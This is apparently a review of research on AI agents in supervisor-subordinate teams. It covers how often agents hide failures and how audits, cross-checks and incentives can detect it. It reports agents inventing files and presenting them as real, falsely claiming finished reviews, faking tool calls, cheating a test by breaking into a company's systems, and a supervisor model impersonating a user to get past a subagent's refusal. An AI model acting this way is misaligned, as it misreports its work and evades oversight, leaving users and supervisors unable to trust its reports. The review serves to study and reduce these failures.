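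The way the teams made decisions could explain much of this lead. If three agents are each right 70% of the time and make independent errors, a majority vote is right 78% of the time, while a leader relying on its own judgement is still right only 70%. Copies of one model share many errors, so voting would help less in practice. Even so, the experiment can't separate the benefit of voting from any harm done by the leader. Small models may also make poor leaders.

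### Whether it matters that the supervisor can check

Agachan and colleagues suggest that review helps when a supervisor can verify the work and does harm when it can only give an opinion. They point out that Wang and colleagues used questions with short, checkable answers, and they describe the tests that favoured flat teams as open-ended or social. They also cite research showing that debates between agents drift from the problem far more often on open-ended tasks.

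Muralidharan and colleagues' results don't fit that description well. All four of their tests had fixed answers, and the flat teams led most clearly on the two that didn't test social judgement.

The explanation works better if it refers to what the supervisor can check rather than what a researcher can score. A researcher marking CommonsenseQA has the answer key, but the team's leader had only its own judgement. In SQuAD 2.0 and MuSiQue, the team receives the text containing the evidence, so a reviewer can look for it. MuSR also provides the whole story, but the answer depends on common-sense inferences that are harder to check, and the hierarchy did worse there with two of the three models. This version still doesn't explain why flat teams had no significant lead on the two social tests, where the leader had nothing to check against either. It also draws on existing results, so those results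 can't count as an independent test.

The laptop experiment didn't test the explanation. The specifications were the easiest part of the report for a supervisor to check, but a stricter count found that 85 of the 86 reports gave all of them correctly, so there was almost nothing for a supervisor to fix. Agachan and colleagues propose testing the explanation directly by comparing revisions triggered by a failed check with revisions that the supervisor orders on its own judgement.

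A simple calculation shows why the ability to check should matter. Let f be the share of work that is faulty. The supervisor rejects a share r of the faulty work, and revision repairs a share k of what it rejects. It also rejects a share w of the sound work, and revision spoils a share m of that. Review then changes the success rate by

f·r·k − (1 − f)·w·m.

Suppose 5% of work is faulty, and a supervisor relying on its own opinion rejects 80% of the faulty work and 20% of the sound work. If revision repairs 90% of the rejected faulty work, review fixes 3.6% of all work. But the supervisor also sends back sound work amounting to 19% of all work, so review does more harm than good if revision spoils more than about 19% of that sound work. If only 1% of work is faulty, this limit falls below 4%. Reviewing by opinion therefore becomes riskier as subordinates get better.

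A supervisor that rejects only work that fails a reliable test has a w close to zero, so it sends back little sound work that revision could spoil. Kim and colleagues found that supervised agents contradicted themselves less often, which also fits, since a supervisor can find a contradiction by comparing two statements.

The supervisor of the eight coding subordinates could therefore send work back only when it can point to a failed test, a missing file or a departure from the agreed date format. It could pass on other comments as suggestions that the subordinate may decline. Agachan and colleagues recommend something close to this, although they don't extend their advice to code.

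Reading the work without sending it back is probably less risky. The workers in the economic models change their behaviour because they expect the manager to know more, but a subordinate with a fresh context window doesn't know what its supervisor will read unless its instructions tell it. An audit that looks for false reports can also be limited to factual questions, such as whether a test ran.

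Demanding better reports could have the same effect as demanding better work, though none of these experiments tested this. If a supervisor tells a subordinate that its report isn't careful enough, "All 40 tests pass" might become "The tests appear to pass", which is a less useful signal. Asking for the test output would give the supervisor something it can check.

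## How and how often AI agents conceal failure

A supervisor that asks for test output still depends on what the subordinate chooses to send. A subordinate that fails may omit the failure from its report or claim success. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) formally defines this behaviour and measures it in 11 language models. The "upward" in the title comes from research on human organisations, where subordinates sometimes hide bad news from superiors to look good or avoid punishment.

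### A definition that leaves out intent

Let g be the goal, τ the log and R the subordinate's final report. Let Φ be a test of success that a judge can apply to either the log or the report, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. An agent conceals a failure when

Φ(R, g) > Φ(τ, g).

Because Φ has only two values, this happens only when the report indicates success and the log shows failure.

Suppose a subordinate coding agent can't open the file that specifies the date format. It might guess the format, take it from a similar file without mentioning the switch, or write its own specification and save it under the missing file's name. Each of these is a concealed failure if the agent's report presents the format as the one in the original file. The definition covers an agent that misread an error message as well as one that set out to mislead, and the supervisor faces the same rework in both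 cases.

Guo and colleagues call the behaviour deception, but their definition can't establish everything that word suggests. Their logs show that agents often had evidence of the failure. In one medical task, the log recorded "Dose found: None", and the agent then gave a specific dose. A lack of information about the failure therefore can't be the cause, but the log doesn't reveal a motive.

The definition also gives Φ only two values, so Φ can't represent a report in which an agent admits three problems and hides a fourth. The definition doesn't cover failures that are missing from the log, such as a conflict between two parts of a program that no test has run together.

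### Broken tools and missing files

Guo and colleagues wrote 200 tasks in fields such as medicine, law and economics, and placed an obstacle in each that kept the agent from completing it as instructed. The instructions didn't encourage lying. GPT-5, which was also one of the 11 models tested, judged the responses. It counted an agent as honest if the agent gave any hint that it had guessed or made something up.

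| Obstacle | Behaviour counted | Average | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tool for reading the file is broken | Not admitting the failure | 62.5% | 27.5% (GPT-4.1) | 97.5% (Kimi K2) |
| The file lacks the necessary information | Not admitting the failure | 76.4% | 55.0% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (Kimi K2) |
| The file is unreadable, but a similar one is nearby | Using the other file without mentioning it | 53.6% | 2.5% (Llama 3.1 405B) | 90.0% (GLM-4.5) |
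| There is no tool for downloading the file | Not admitting the failure | 72.0% | 30.0% (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 97.5% (two models) |
| The file to download doesn't exist | Not admitting the failure | 60.7% | 0% (GPT-5) | 82.5% (DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus) |

In the download tasks, some agents made up the document, saved it and presented it as the real one. On average they did this in 22.3% of cases where the download tool was missing and 45.0% of cases where the document didn't exist. DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus did it in 70% of cases where the document didn't exist. GPT-5 also often wrote a file, but usually labelled it synthetic.

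These percentages apply only to tasks with an obstacle. If 5% of a subordinate's tasks had one and it concealed 62.5% of the resulting failures, about 3% of all its reports would be false.

Guo and colleagues then changed the instructions for three of the models that concealed failure most often. The table gives the share of cases in which each model concealed the failure before and after the change.

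| Change | DeepSeek V3.1 Terminus | Kimi K2 | GLM-4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the required answer format | 87.5% → 47.5% | 95.0% → 72.5% | 87.5% → 52.5% |
| Remove the task that follows the download | 90.0% → 70.0% | 90.0% → 76.3% | 62.5% → 60.0% |
| Tell the agent not to guess and to report problems | 63.8% → 25.0% | 83.3% → 50.0% | 77.5% → 30.0% |

A strict answer format can prevent an agent from admitting failure. For example, an agent that has to answer A, B, C or D can't say that it never opened the file. A follow-up task gives the agent something else to report on, though removing that task didn't reduce the number of made-up files. Asking for honesty greatly reduced concealment in all three models, but they still concealed between a quarter and a half of their failures.

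### From a user to a supervisor

The agents in this experiment reported to a user who saw only the final report. A supervisor that reads only reports is in the same position, although it can open the log or try the broken tool itself. Supervisors also tend to ask for reports in a fixed format and assign tasks with several steps, and both practices made concealment more common. A structured report therefore needs a field where the subordinate can admit failure.

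In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 2.5 Flash look up values such as account balances in fictional company systems, and made every lookup return something unusable. The model answered dishonestly in 14.1% of 688 cases, either presenting a value it didn't have or inventing a reason for withholding it. When they required the model to state "OK" or "FAILED" before answering, the rate fell to 0.87%. The change improved 92 answers and made one worse. This status field takes only a few tokens, so a supervisor could require it in every report.

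The type of failure mattered even more than the instructions. The model never answered dishonestly under the standard prompt when the tool returned an error message, but it answered dishonestly 45.3% of the time when the tool indicated success and blacked out the value. Giving agents clearer error messages may therefore be as important as making them honest.

This is hard to reconcile with Guo and colleagues' results, because their broken tools also returned error messages, and agents still concealed most of the failures. The tasks may explain the difference. An agent can guess the answer to a multiple-choice medical question, but it has no basis for guessing about a fictional bank account. Coding work is probably closer to the medical questions, since an agent that can't read a specification can usually write something plausible.

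Dividing work among agents may also lead to false reports. In *The Unreliable Progress Bar*, agents falsely reported a task as complete in 6.2% of cases under ordinary conditions. The rate rose to 64.4% when the researchers removed a tool the agent needed and assigned the unfinished step to another system. The researchers made both changes together, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. An agent may have treated a step as done once another system was responsible for it. A supervisor that reassigns part of a task could guard against this by asking each subordinate which steps it completed itself.

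### Rates in newer models

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, on tasks with no obstacles. Agents had to review a set of files that fitted within their context windows, for example to audit a billing service for security flaws. Smyth and colleagues used the logs to work out which files each agent had opened, and counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even one line found only in that file.

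In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. The final responses in those incomplete runs fell into three groups:

- 52.8% claimed a complete review.
- 27.5% didn't mention the gap.
- 19.6% admitted it.

The share that misled the reader, by a false claim or by omission, ranged from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna. Within a model family, more capable models were no more honest about incomplete reviews.

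The false claims also hid real problems. Smyth and colleagues had planted defects in the files, and agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of them, compared with 32.4% for agents that opened every file. Agents that admitted an incomplete review missed 76.8%, but their readers knew that the remaining files still needed review.

These rates are probably higher than a supervisor would see in ordinary work. Smyth and colleagues made the five scenarios demanding, partly because simpler sets of files didn't reliably produce the behaviour. They also refined the scenarios mainly by testing them on Claude Opus, which may have biased the comparison against Anthropic's models.

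In a further 1,200 runs, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to use subordinates or prohibited it. Agents that had to delegate were more likely to open every file. But when their reviews were still incomplete, 83% to 100% of their final responses, depending on the model, didn't say so. Among the Claude models, this share was higher when delegation was required than when it was prohibited. A supervising agent may not know which files its subordinates skipped, and may combine several vague reports into one confident claim. They quote Anthropic's admission that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

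An admission rate of 19.6% would make the failure flag in the running example useless, because it is just below the roughly 21% at which the flag starts to affect the supervisor's decisions. This is true whether subordinates overlook their failures or notice them and don't report them.

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) found that false claims of success varied widely between settings. In simulated customer service, agents claimed success in 45% of the airline tasks they failed and 47% of the retail tasks. They did so in only 3% of failed telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result. If the coding subordinates admitted failures as often as the retail agents did (28%), expected token use would be about 18,800 per subordinate. At the telecom agents' rate of 79%, it would be about 6,500. The telecom tasks differed in other ways too, so the comparison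 doesn't prove that checking made the agents honest. False claims also varied by model, from 13% to 79% of a model's failures across the three settings.

AI companies report progress on their own tests. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model, states that the model falsely claims less often than earlier models that it has completed a task. Under pressure, though, it more often complies with instructions to lie when the harm seems low. OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many signs of serious misbehaviour as with GPT-5.6 Sol, though this count covers much more than false reports.

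A low rate of concealment on one test may be a poor guide to the rate on another. According to Digital Applied (2026), a secondary source, the rate of dishonest code summaries in Anthropic's tests was 4.6% for Claude Fable 5 and 65.2% for the older Sonnet 4.6. Yet in Smyth and colleagues' experiment, Fable 5 misled the reader in about three-quarters of its incomplete reviews. A supervisor therefore needs a rate for the kind of task it supervises, which it can estimate by comparing a sample of reports with the logs.

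Supervisors can mislead subordinates as well. Anthropic describes a case in which a subordinate refused to post a code review because a message from another agent didn't count as the user's consent. The supervisor, Fable 5.1, then prepared a new subordinate with instructions that impersonated the user and claimed that the user had written the review. The user had typed only "post". Security software blocked the command. Anthropic found such workarounds in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it monitored, but a subordinate still can't always trust what its supervisor tells it, which matters if its report depends on what it believes the user approved.

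### What users notice

Agents also make false reports outside experiments, but evidence from everyday use can't establish how often. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 20,574 real coding sessions and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to what an agent had done. In 22.58% of these episodes, the agent had misreported its own work, often by claiming success too early.

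That share grew over time even as problems of all kinds became less frequent. The growth may partly reflect a change in how people use agents. Misreporting was more common in command-line sessions, where developers tend to delegate larger tasks, and those sessions made up more of the later data. The increase wasn't statistically significant within either command-line sessions or code-editor sessions alone.

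In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) searched 163,487 Reddit posts for complaints about delegation and found 6,623 descriptions of failures. Of these, 17.3% involved some kind of misrepresentation, and 10.3% concerned the agent's own actions. One user learned that an agent had reported updating all 15 files but had left one unchanged.

The 10.3% figure is a share of complaints, so it doesn't measure how often agents misreport their work. Mittal and colleagues also surveyed 73 experienced users and found no correlation between how often a type of failure appeared on Reddit and how many of those users had experienced it. People can post only about failures they notice, and the surveyed users expected more serious types of failure to be harder to notice (a rank correlation of −0.61). They rated false accounts of an agent's actions as both serious and hard to notice.

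Both studies therefore miss the failures that agents concealed successfully. An AI supervisor that estimates agents' honesty from the false reports it discovers will miss them too, and will place the most trust in the agents that are best at concealment. Users who had dealt with misrepresentation often responded by checking the work themselves. A user whose agent had gone beyond its assigned task likewise now reviews the code changes instead of trusting the agent's summary.

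### Rewarding admissions

Training may explain why agents conceal failures. Developers train models partly by rewarding outputs a grader approves of, and a grader that sees only the final response can reward a convincing but false claim of success as highly as finished work. Smyth and colleagues consider this a plausible cause of their results but didn't test it.

Suppose a grader catches false claims of success with probability d, and a false claim earns a reward of 1 if the grader misses it and 0 if the grader catches it. A false claim then earns 1 − d on average, so admitting failure has to earn more than that to be worthwhile. If the grader catches 30% of false claims, an admission has to earn more than 0.7. But a model that can earn over 0.7 by giving up has little reason to work hard for a reward of 1. A better grader reduces this problem because it lowers the reward that an admission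 needs.

OpenAI has tried to avoid the problem by rewarding honesty separately from task performance. Its *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an early method that trains a model to report when it has broken instructions or taken an unintended shortcut. According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, researchers gave GPT-5 ordinary training tasks and, a quarter of the time, had it report afterwards on whether it had complied with OpenAI's safety policy. Four of the researchers, quoted by Willison (2026), explain that the confession receives a reward only for its honesty, and that the model keeps its task reward even if it confesses to cheating.

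A model trained this way loses nothing by confessing, so the size of the task reward no longer affects whether it confesses. But the training leaves the reward for cheating in place, and the model can't confess to a failure it never noticed. A confession would also give the supervisor a second short report to read. If each of the eight coding subordinates wrote a 100-token confession, the supervisor would have 800 more tokens to read.

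Training against one form of concealment may not prevent others. In Guo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5 always admitted that a document didn't exist, but it concealed 72.5% of failures caused by a missing download tool. Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI had earlier reduced false claims in its o3 model by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding honest admissions. The later GPT-5.6 models still misled the reader in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. Those reviews were possible but tedious, and a model that has learned to admit when a task is impossible may not have learned to admit that it left a possible one unfinished.

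### Why silence is not proof of success

More than a quarter of the incomplete reviews made no false claim but didn't mention the gap. Economists have studied what a reader should conclude from such an omission. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom considered a seller who knows a product's quality and can prove it at no cost, and who may stay silent but can't lie.

Suppose buyers assume that silent sellers have goods of average quality. Sellers with better goods will then prove their quality, which lowers the average among those who stay silent. The best of the remaining sellers then gain by doing the same, and this continues until only the worst seller has nothing to gain. Buyers can therefore assume that a silent seller has the worst goods.

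If every subordinate can attach its test output, a supervisor should assume that a subordinate that attaches none has failed. But this works only if the supervisor knows that the output exists. Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that when some managers have no information to disclose and can't prove it, managers with bad news can stay silent and pass for them.

Suppose quality is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and a share p of senders have nothing to disclose. A reader should then value silence at

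√p / (1 + √p),

and informed senders disclose only if their quality is above this value. If p is 4%, silence is worth about 0.17 and the worst sixth of informed senders stay silent. If p is 25%, silence is worth 0.33 and the worst third do.

For the coding subordinates, let p be the share that can't supply test output for an innocent reason, such as a test server that was down. If 5% of subordinates fail, whether or not they have output, and those with bad output never send it, the probability that a silent subordinate has failed is

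0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95p).

This probability is 100% when p is zero, 34% when p is 10% and about 10% when p is 50%. All three exceed the 4% at which checking becomes worthwhile, so the supervisor should open the log whenever the output is missing. But if only 1% of subordinates fail, the probability drops below 4% once p reaches about a quarter. The supervisor should then accept missing output, and it will miss the failures that this conceals. It can prevent this by reducing the number of innocent explanations for missing output, for example by having software save the output of every test.

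Exception reporting makes failure even easier for a subordinate to conceal, because subordinates that succeed are silent too. If failing subordinates never report, silence leaves the estimated failure rate unchanged at 5%.

The supervisor can make these inferences even if its subordinates don't reason strategically, as long as it knows how often successful and failed subordinates leave out their output. The more serious limitation is that Grossman, Milgrom and Dye assume a sender can't make false disclosures, while agents in the experiments often did. Their reasoning applies to test output that a subordinate can't alter, but not to a subordinate's statement that the tests passed.

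Some agents have also tried to forge such evidence. Smyth and colleagues describe an incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a test. The agents expected a grader to inspect their logs. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts. A supervisor should therefore get test output from a system that its subordinates can't write to.

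## How to detect concealed failure

A failure flag saves tokens only if subordinates raise it often enough. A concealed failure uses as many of the supervisor's tokens as an unnoticed one, so the earlier result for unnoticed failures also applies here. In the running example, flags stop saving tokens once subordinates conceal about 77% of their failures. Several models in the previous section's tests concealed a larger share than that.

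To detect concealed failure, the supervisor needs evidence that doesn't depend on the subordinate's honesty. It can audit reports, compare reports from subordinates that saw the same thing, or have subordinates check each other.

### When an audit pays

The running example has assumed so far that reading a log reveals any failure, but a real auditor misses some. If an audit uses a tokens and finds a share d of failures, and a late failure wastes L tokens, the audit is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above

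a/(dL).

An auditor that reads a 20,000-token log and finds 80% of failures therefore saves more tokens than it uses only when the chance of failure is above 5%, up from the 4% found earlier. The coding subordinates fail 5% of the time, so without flags, auditing all their work saves no more tokens than it uses. With flags, auditing the unflagged work usually uses more tokens than it saves. For example, if subordinates conceal half their failures, about 2.6% of unflagged work has failed, and reading a log uses 20,000 tokens to save an average of 10,300.

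Smaller audits have much lower thresholds, even if they miss more. The figures in the last two rows below are guesses, but a supervisor could measure its own.

| Audit | Tokens | Share of failures found | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the whole log | 20,000 | 80% | 5% |
| Read the last test output and the list of changed files | 2,000 | 60% | 0.7% |
| Check that the promised files exist | 100 | 10% | 0.2% |

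The supervisor can also use a small audit to decide which logs to open. Suppose the 2,000-token audit raises an alarm for 60% of concealed failures and 5% of sound work. When half of all failures are concealed, 24% of the alarms are real, so opening those logs is worthwhile. Work that raises no alarm has a 1.1% chance of having failed, so the supervisor should leave those logs closed. The two steps use about 3,300 tokens per unflagged report and save about 6,200.

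Random audits have a different use, which is finding out how honest the reports are. If 5% of reports are false and an audit catches 80% of the false ones it examines, each random audit has a 4% chance of catching one. The chance that n audits catch at least one is

1 − 0.96ⁿ,

which reaches 95% at 74 audits. At 20,000 tokens each, these use 1.48 million tokens, about as many as three late failures waste. If only 1% of reports are false, the supervisor needs 373 audits. Auditing all eight coding subordinates once gives only a 28% chance of catching anything, so a supervisor would have to pool results from many projects.

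Even 74 audits give only a rough estimate of how many reports are false. If the true rate is 5%, they should catch about three false reports, but catching three is also consistent with any rate from about 1% to 14%. Auditing every log would be a waste at some rates in that range and would save a lot at others.

### Paying to verify only some reports

An audit can also be worthwhile because it prevents lies. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, worked out how two parties should agree in advance on when to audit. One party, such as a firm that has borrowed money, learns the return on a project, which the lender can learn only through a costly audit.

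Without an audit, the firm has to pay a fixed amount, because if the payment depended on the return it claimed, it would always claim whichever return required the smallest payment. With an audit, the payment can depend on the true return, but the payment plus the cost of the audit must be less than the fixed amount, or the firm would not ask for an audit when it was supposed to. Under some further conditions, the best agreement of this kind requires audits only for returns below a cut-off. This looks like ordinary debt, where a firm pays a fixed sum unless it declares bankruptcy and opens its books.

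Townsend then showed that auditing a random subset of low claims can be better still. Suppose a project returns either 40 or 100, and the firm owes the lender 20 after a low return and 70 after a high one. A firm that earned 100 keeps 30 if it reports truthfully. If it claims 40, it keeps 80 when it isn't audited and, under a harsh enough agreement, nothing when it is. If the firm cares only about its average gain, it does better by telling the truth once the lender audits more than 62.5% of low claims. Fewer audits are enough to deter a firm that dislikes risk.

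This firm gains by claiming a bad result, so the lender doesn't need to audit good results. But a coding subordinate trained to win approval gains by claiming a good result. At least 95% of the reports in the running example claim success, so auditing every suspect claim would mean auditing almost every report. Random selection therefore matters even more here than in Townsend's setting.

Let g be what a subordinate gains from a false claim that nobody catches, and F what it loses if it is caught. If the supervisor audits a share π of success reports, a false claim doesn't pay when

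πd > g/(g + F).

If F is nine times g and audits detect 80% of the concealed failures they examine, auditing one success report in eight is enough. This uses about 2,400 tokens per subordinate. If subordinates had been concealing half their failures and now flag all of them, the supervisor saves about 9,600 tokens net. If the audits don't change their behaviour, they catch a tenth of the concealed failures and the supervisor loses about 1,200 tokens net.

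Random audits may be worthwhile only if the subordinate has something to lose. Townsend assumes that it does, that audits are never wrong, and that both parties are bound by the agreed audit probabilities. Keeping to those probabilities is hard because, if deterrence works, audits find almost nothing, and a supervisor trying to save tokens has a reason to stop auditing. Letting software choose which reports to audit would avoid this problem.

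### What to compare a report with

An auditor can compare a report with the log or with the finished work. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026), a system for long computer tasks, has its auditor check the finished work. The auditor receives the task, the acceptance criteria and the subordinate's report, but not the log or the subordinate's reasoning. It may use the report to find the relevant files, but must judge for itself whether they meet the criteria. It also checks where the files came from and whether the subordinate deleted anything it should have kept. The system marks a step as done only on the basis of the auditor's findings.

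An audit is more useful if it produces evidence that the supervisor can check. *Agent-as-a-Verifier* (2026) breaks a finished run into claims, works out what would have to be true for each, carries out the checks and keeps the evidence. On 445 runs of command-line tasks, it judged success more accurately than the strongest method tested in which a model only scores the run. In one case, the official test had accepted a program that broke a condition stated in the task, and the verifier kept an example that made the program fail. A supervisor can run such an example in one step, but it would have to trust a score without checking it.

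Software can search the log for a reported result, but finding it there doesn't show that the report is accurate. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined research papers that AI agents had written about their own experiments, and labelled 256 of the reported numbers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers appeared in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared somewhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these.

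Their own checker also compares the words around the number in the paper with the labels around it in the files. It then repeats the comparison for up to ten slightly different numbers and certifies the original only if the original matches better than all of them. One paper reported a result of 0.1000, which appeared 24 times in the agent's files. The best match was a setting the agent had chosen, not a result, so the checker didn't certify the number.

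A coding supervisor could make the same mistake with the report "All 40 tests pass". The log may show 40 tests passing in a run from before the subordinate's last edit. The audit has to confirm that the run came after that edit and covered the right tests.

Human reviewers agreed with the checker on 78 of the 85 certified numbers they reviewed (92%). But the checker certified only 23% of the numbers, and most of those it didn't certify were also genuine (57% in one sample and 72% in another). A supervisor that rejected every uncertified claim would send back a lot of sound work, and revision could spoil it. A language model given the same evidence recognised more of the genuine numbers but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend using both the checker and a language model. In the coding team, the checker could accept the claims it can certify,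 and a model could review the rest.

All of this assumes that the log is accurate. *Hearsay* (2026) tests whether an auditor can tell when someone has altered an agent's record. Given one unfamiliar record at a time, its checks caught 109 of 115 planted changes: all 28 rewritten entries, 43 of 44 omissions and 38 of 43 fabrications. The false alarm rate is less certain, because some exceptions to the rules were written after the records had been read. Keeping the log, like the test output, where subordinates can't change it is simpler than detecting changes afterwards.

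### Comparing overlapping reports

A supervisor can sometimes catch a false report without opening any log, by comparing it with the report of another subordinate that saw the same thing. Anthropic tested how well its models do this in an August 2026 experiment. A listener had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, about a world it couldn't see. Four scripted scouts reported on overlapping parts of that world. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the listener that any source might be unreliable.

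In a second experiment, four agents had to choose between two options, for example in hiring or buying property. The facts they all had favoured the worse option, and each fact that favoured the better one was known to only one agent. The agents discussed the choice, then each voted. Anthropic ran 400 groups per model.

| Test | Mythos 5 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions with one lying source | About 85% | As low as 62%, for Sonnet models |
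| Groups that chose the better option | About 85% | 17% to 36% |
| The same choice by one agent with all the facts | Near 100% | Near 100% |

The first row shows results for the routing task as the scout lied more often. The figures in the second row are worse than they look, because most of the models did about as well as agents voting at random, or worse. A majority of four voters is three, so random voting would have chosen the better option 31% of the time. A single agent with the same facts almost never failed. In the groups, someone either didn't mention a decisive fact or didn't persuade the others that it mattered.

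Making the listener more suspicious in response to the first result would make the second problem worse. Suppose a supervisor starts out 90% confident in any report, and each subordinate is right 90% of the time about what it has seen, with independent errors. If two other subordinates saw the same thing and contradict a report, the supervisor's confidence in it should fall to 10%. If they never saw it, their silence is not evidence against the report, and the supervisor should remain 90% confident.

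If the supervisor is more suspicious and starts with 50% confidence in each report, its confidence in the contradicted report falls to about 1%, which hardly changes what it should do. But its confidence in the report from the only witness falls from 90% to 50%, so it may ignore a true warning. Making the supervisor more trusting has the opposite effect. Anthropic makes the same point about a single "dial" for trust, and notes that human institutions treat different witnesses differently. A court, for example, discounts testimony from someone with an interest in the case but protects a lone witness.

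The supervisor needs to know which subordinates could have seen the problem. If one subordinate warns that the date format has changed and seven report no problem with dates, the seven reports are not evidence against the warning unless some of those subordinates opened the date code. The supervisor can check this easily in the log, since software can list which files each subordinate read. It could also ask each subordinate, before any discussion, what information it has that the others probably don't.

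Overlap usually has to be arranged, and it takes more tokens than the extra reports alone. Suppose the supervisor uses 2,000 tokens to have a second subordinate repeat a random tenth of another's work. The repeated part has only a 10% chance of containing a given failure. If the second subordinate reports 80% of the failures it encounters, the overlap is worthwhile when the chance of failure is above 5%, the same threshold as for reading the whole log. Overlap does better than that only where failures are concentrated, such as at an interface between two subordinates' work. Asking both which date format they used takes perhaps 20 tokens and repeats no work.

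A supervisor also can't tell from two conflicting reports alone which one is false. In the lying-scout experiment, Anthropic's ideal listener stopped trusting a scout only after two others had contradicted it. The supervisor can open a log to check, which is now worthwhile because at least one report is wrong.

### Why peer monitoring should form a chain

Subordinates working on related parts of a program can often judge each other's work well because they have already read much of the relevant code. But a subordinate that hasn't done its own work properly is a poor judge of the others' work. *Monitoring Hierarchies in Knowledge Production* (Ichihashi, Li and Zou, 2026) examines who should check whom when the checkers also need an incentive to work.

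In their model, tasks lie along a line, and each has an unknown state, A or B. An agent that puts in effort, at a cost of c, learns the state of its own task and reports it. An agent that doesn't might report anything. The supervisor knows only the state at its own end of the line. Neighbouring tasks tend to have the same state, and two tasks at a scaled distance x match with probability

(1 + e^(−x))/2.

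The supervisor can pay an agent a bonus when its report matches a report from someone it trusts. An agent that works matches with the probability above, while one that guesses matches half the time. To make work worthwhile, the bonus has to be at least 2c·e^x, and the agent then receives an average of

c(1 + e^x).

This cost rises faster and faster with distance. If one agent is at distance 1 from the supervisor and another is at distance 2, monitoring them directly costs 3.7c and 8.4c, or 12.1c in total. But the second agent is only 1 away from the first. If the supervisor checks the first agent and uses its report to check the second, each check costs 3.7c and the total falls to 7.4c.

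| Who checks whom | Total cost |
|---|---|
| The supervisor checks both agents | 12.1c |
| The supervisor checks the far agent, then both check the near one | 10.9c |
| The supervisor checks the near agent, which checks the far one | 7.4c |
| As in the row above, but the far agent also helps to check the near one | 6.3c |

The last arrangement is the cheapest because it uses more information, but it can collapse from both agents working to neither working, and both outcomes are stable. If the near agent stops working, its report is a guess, and the far agent will match it half the time whether or not the far agent works. The far agent therefore stops too. The near agent's bonus was set on the assumption that the far agent's reports would be useful, so it is now too small to make the near agent start again.

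Ichihashi and colleagues require a contract that rules out the second outcome. The first agent must want to work whatever the others do, the second must want to work given that the first does, and so on. Only the supervisor, or agents whose own effort is already assured, can then check an agent, so no checking goes in a circle. The chain is the cheapest remaining arrangement because it replaces long distances with short ones. The supervisor's own knowledge also adds nothing once the nearest checked agent can judge the next one. The chain costs 1.1c more than mutual checking, but it does not depend on everyone's good faith.

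A less obvious drawback of the chain is that it leads the supervisor to assign tasks that are closer together, which are easier to monitor but yield overlapping information. In an example with four agents, the best spacing is 0.22 of the line for information alone, but 0.16 once monitoring is taken into account. The team therefore explores less of the problem and stays closer to what the supervisor already knows.

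Secrecy can remove most of this cost. The supervisor usually gives the agents different tasks, but occasionally gives two of them the same task without telling them, and pays a large bonus for a matching report. Since an agent can't tell which tasks are shared, it has to work on every one. In theory the cost for two agents can fall almost to 4c, but only if the bonuses are enormous and very rarely paid. The agents also must not coordinate their reports, and bribes between them would be a serious problem.

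A coding supervisor can run its checks in the same order. It would start with a module that it can test itself, then have the subordinate that wrote the module check the code that depends on that module. It could also secretly assign one task in twenty to two subordinates, which would add an average of 1,000 tokens per task.

### What replaces wages

The table shows savings in pay, but coding subordinates aren't paid. Anthropic describes agents as having "no reputation to lose" and no courts or colleagues to hold them to account. Unless something else gives an agent a reason to work and report honestly, the supervisor has to manage it without relying on such a reason.

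Rewards in training are the closest substitute. A developer could reward a subordinate when its report matches a reliable checker's, and hope that the habit lasts after training. But the bonus in the model works because A and B are equally likely. If only 5% of work fails, a subordinate that always reports success will match an honest checker 95% of the time without looking at the work. Even if the checker knows the exact answer, an equal bonus for every match would have to be 20c to make looking worthwhile.

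Rewarding agreement on a failure, the rarer match, more than agreement on a success solves this. If agreement on a failure earns 20c and agreement on a success earns about 1.05c, neither "always success" nor "always failure" beats doing the work, and the average reward falls to 2c. A developer could get a similar effect by planting failures in half of the training tasks, so that a model can't do well by assuming success. Both methods still reward agreement with the checker, so the model would learn any blind spot the checker has.

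A supervisor can also keep a record of audit results and assign less work to models that conceal more. This helps even if it doesn't change how the models behave. In the running example, a subtask takes about 6,300 tokens with a model that conceals 20% of its failures and about 15,900 with one that conceals 60%, so choosing the first saves about 9,600 tokens per subtask. The record may not apply to a new version of the model or a different kind of task, though.

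Finally, the software could refuse to count a subtask as finished until it passes a check. Having its work accepted might motivate a model trained to complete tasks in somewhat the way a wage motivates a worker, but none of these papers tests this. Until someone does, it is safer to value audits and peer checks for the failures they find, without relying on any deterrent effect.

Even without incentives, there is a weaker argument for a chain. At a distance of 2, the supervisor's own knowledge matches a correct report 57% of the time, barely better than chance, while the nearer agent's report matches it 68% of the time. The nearer agent is a more informative checker as long as its own work is sound, so the supervisor should still verify that agent first.

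### When the checker makes the same mistakes

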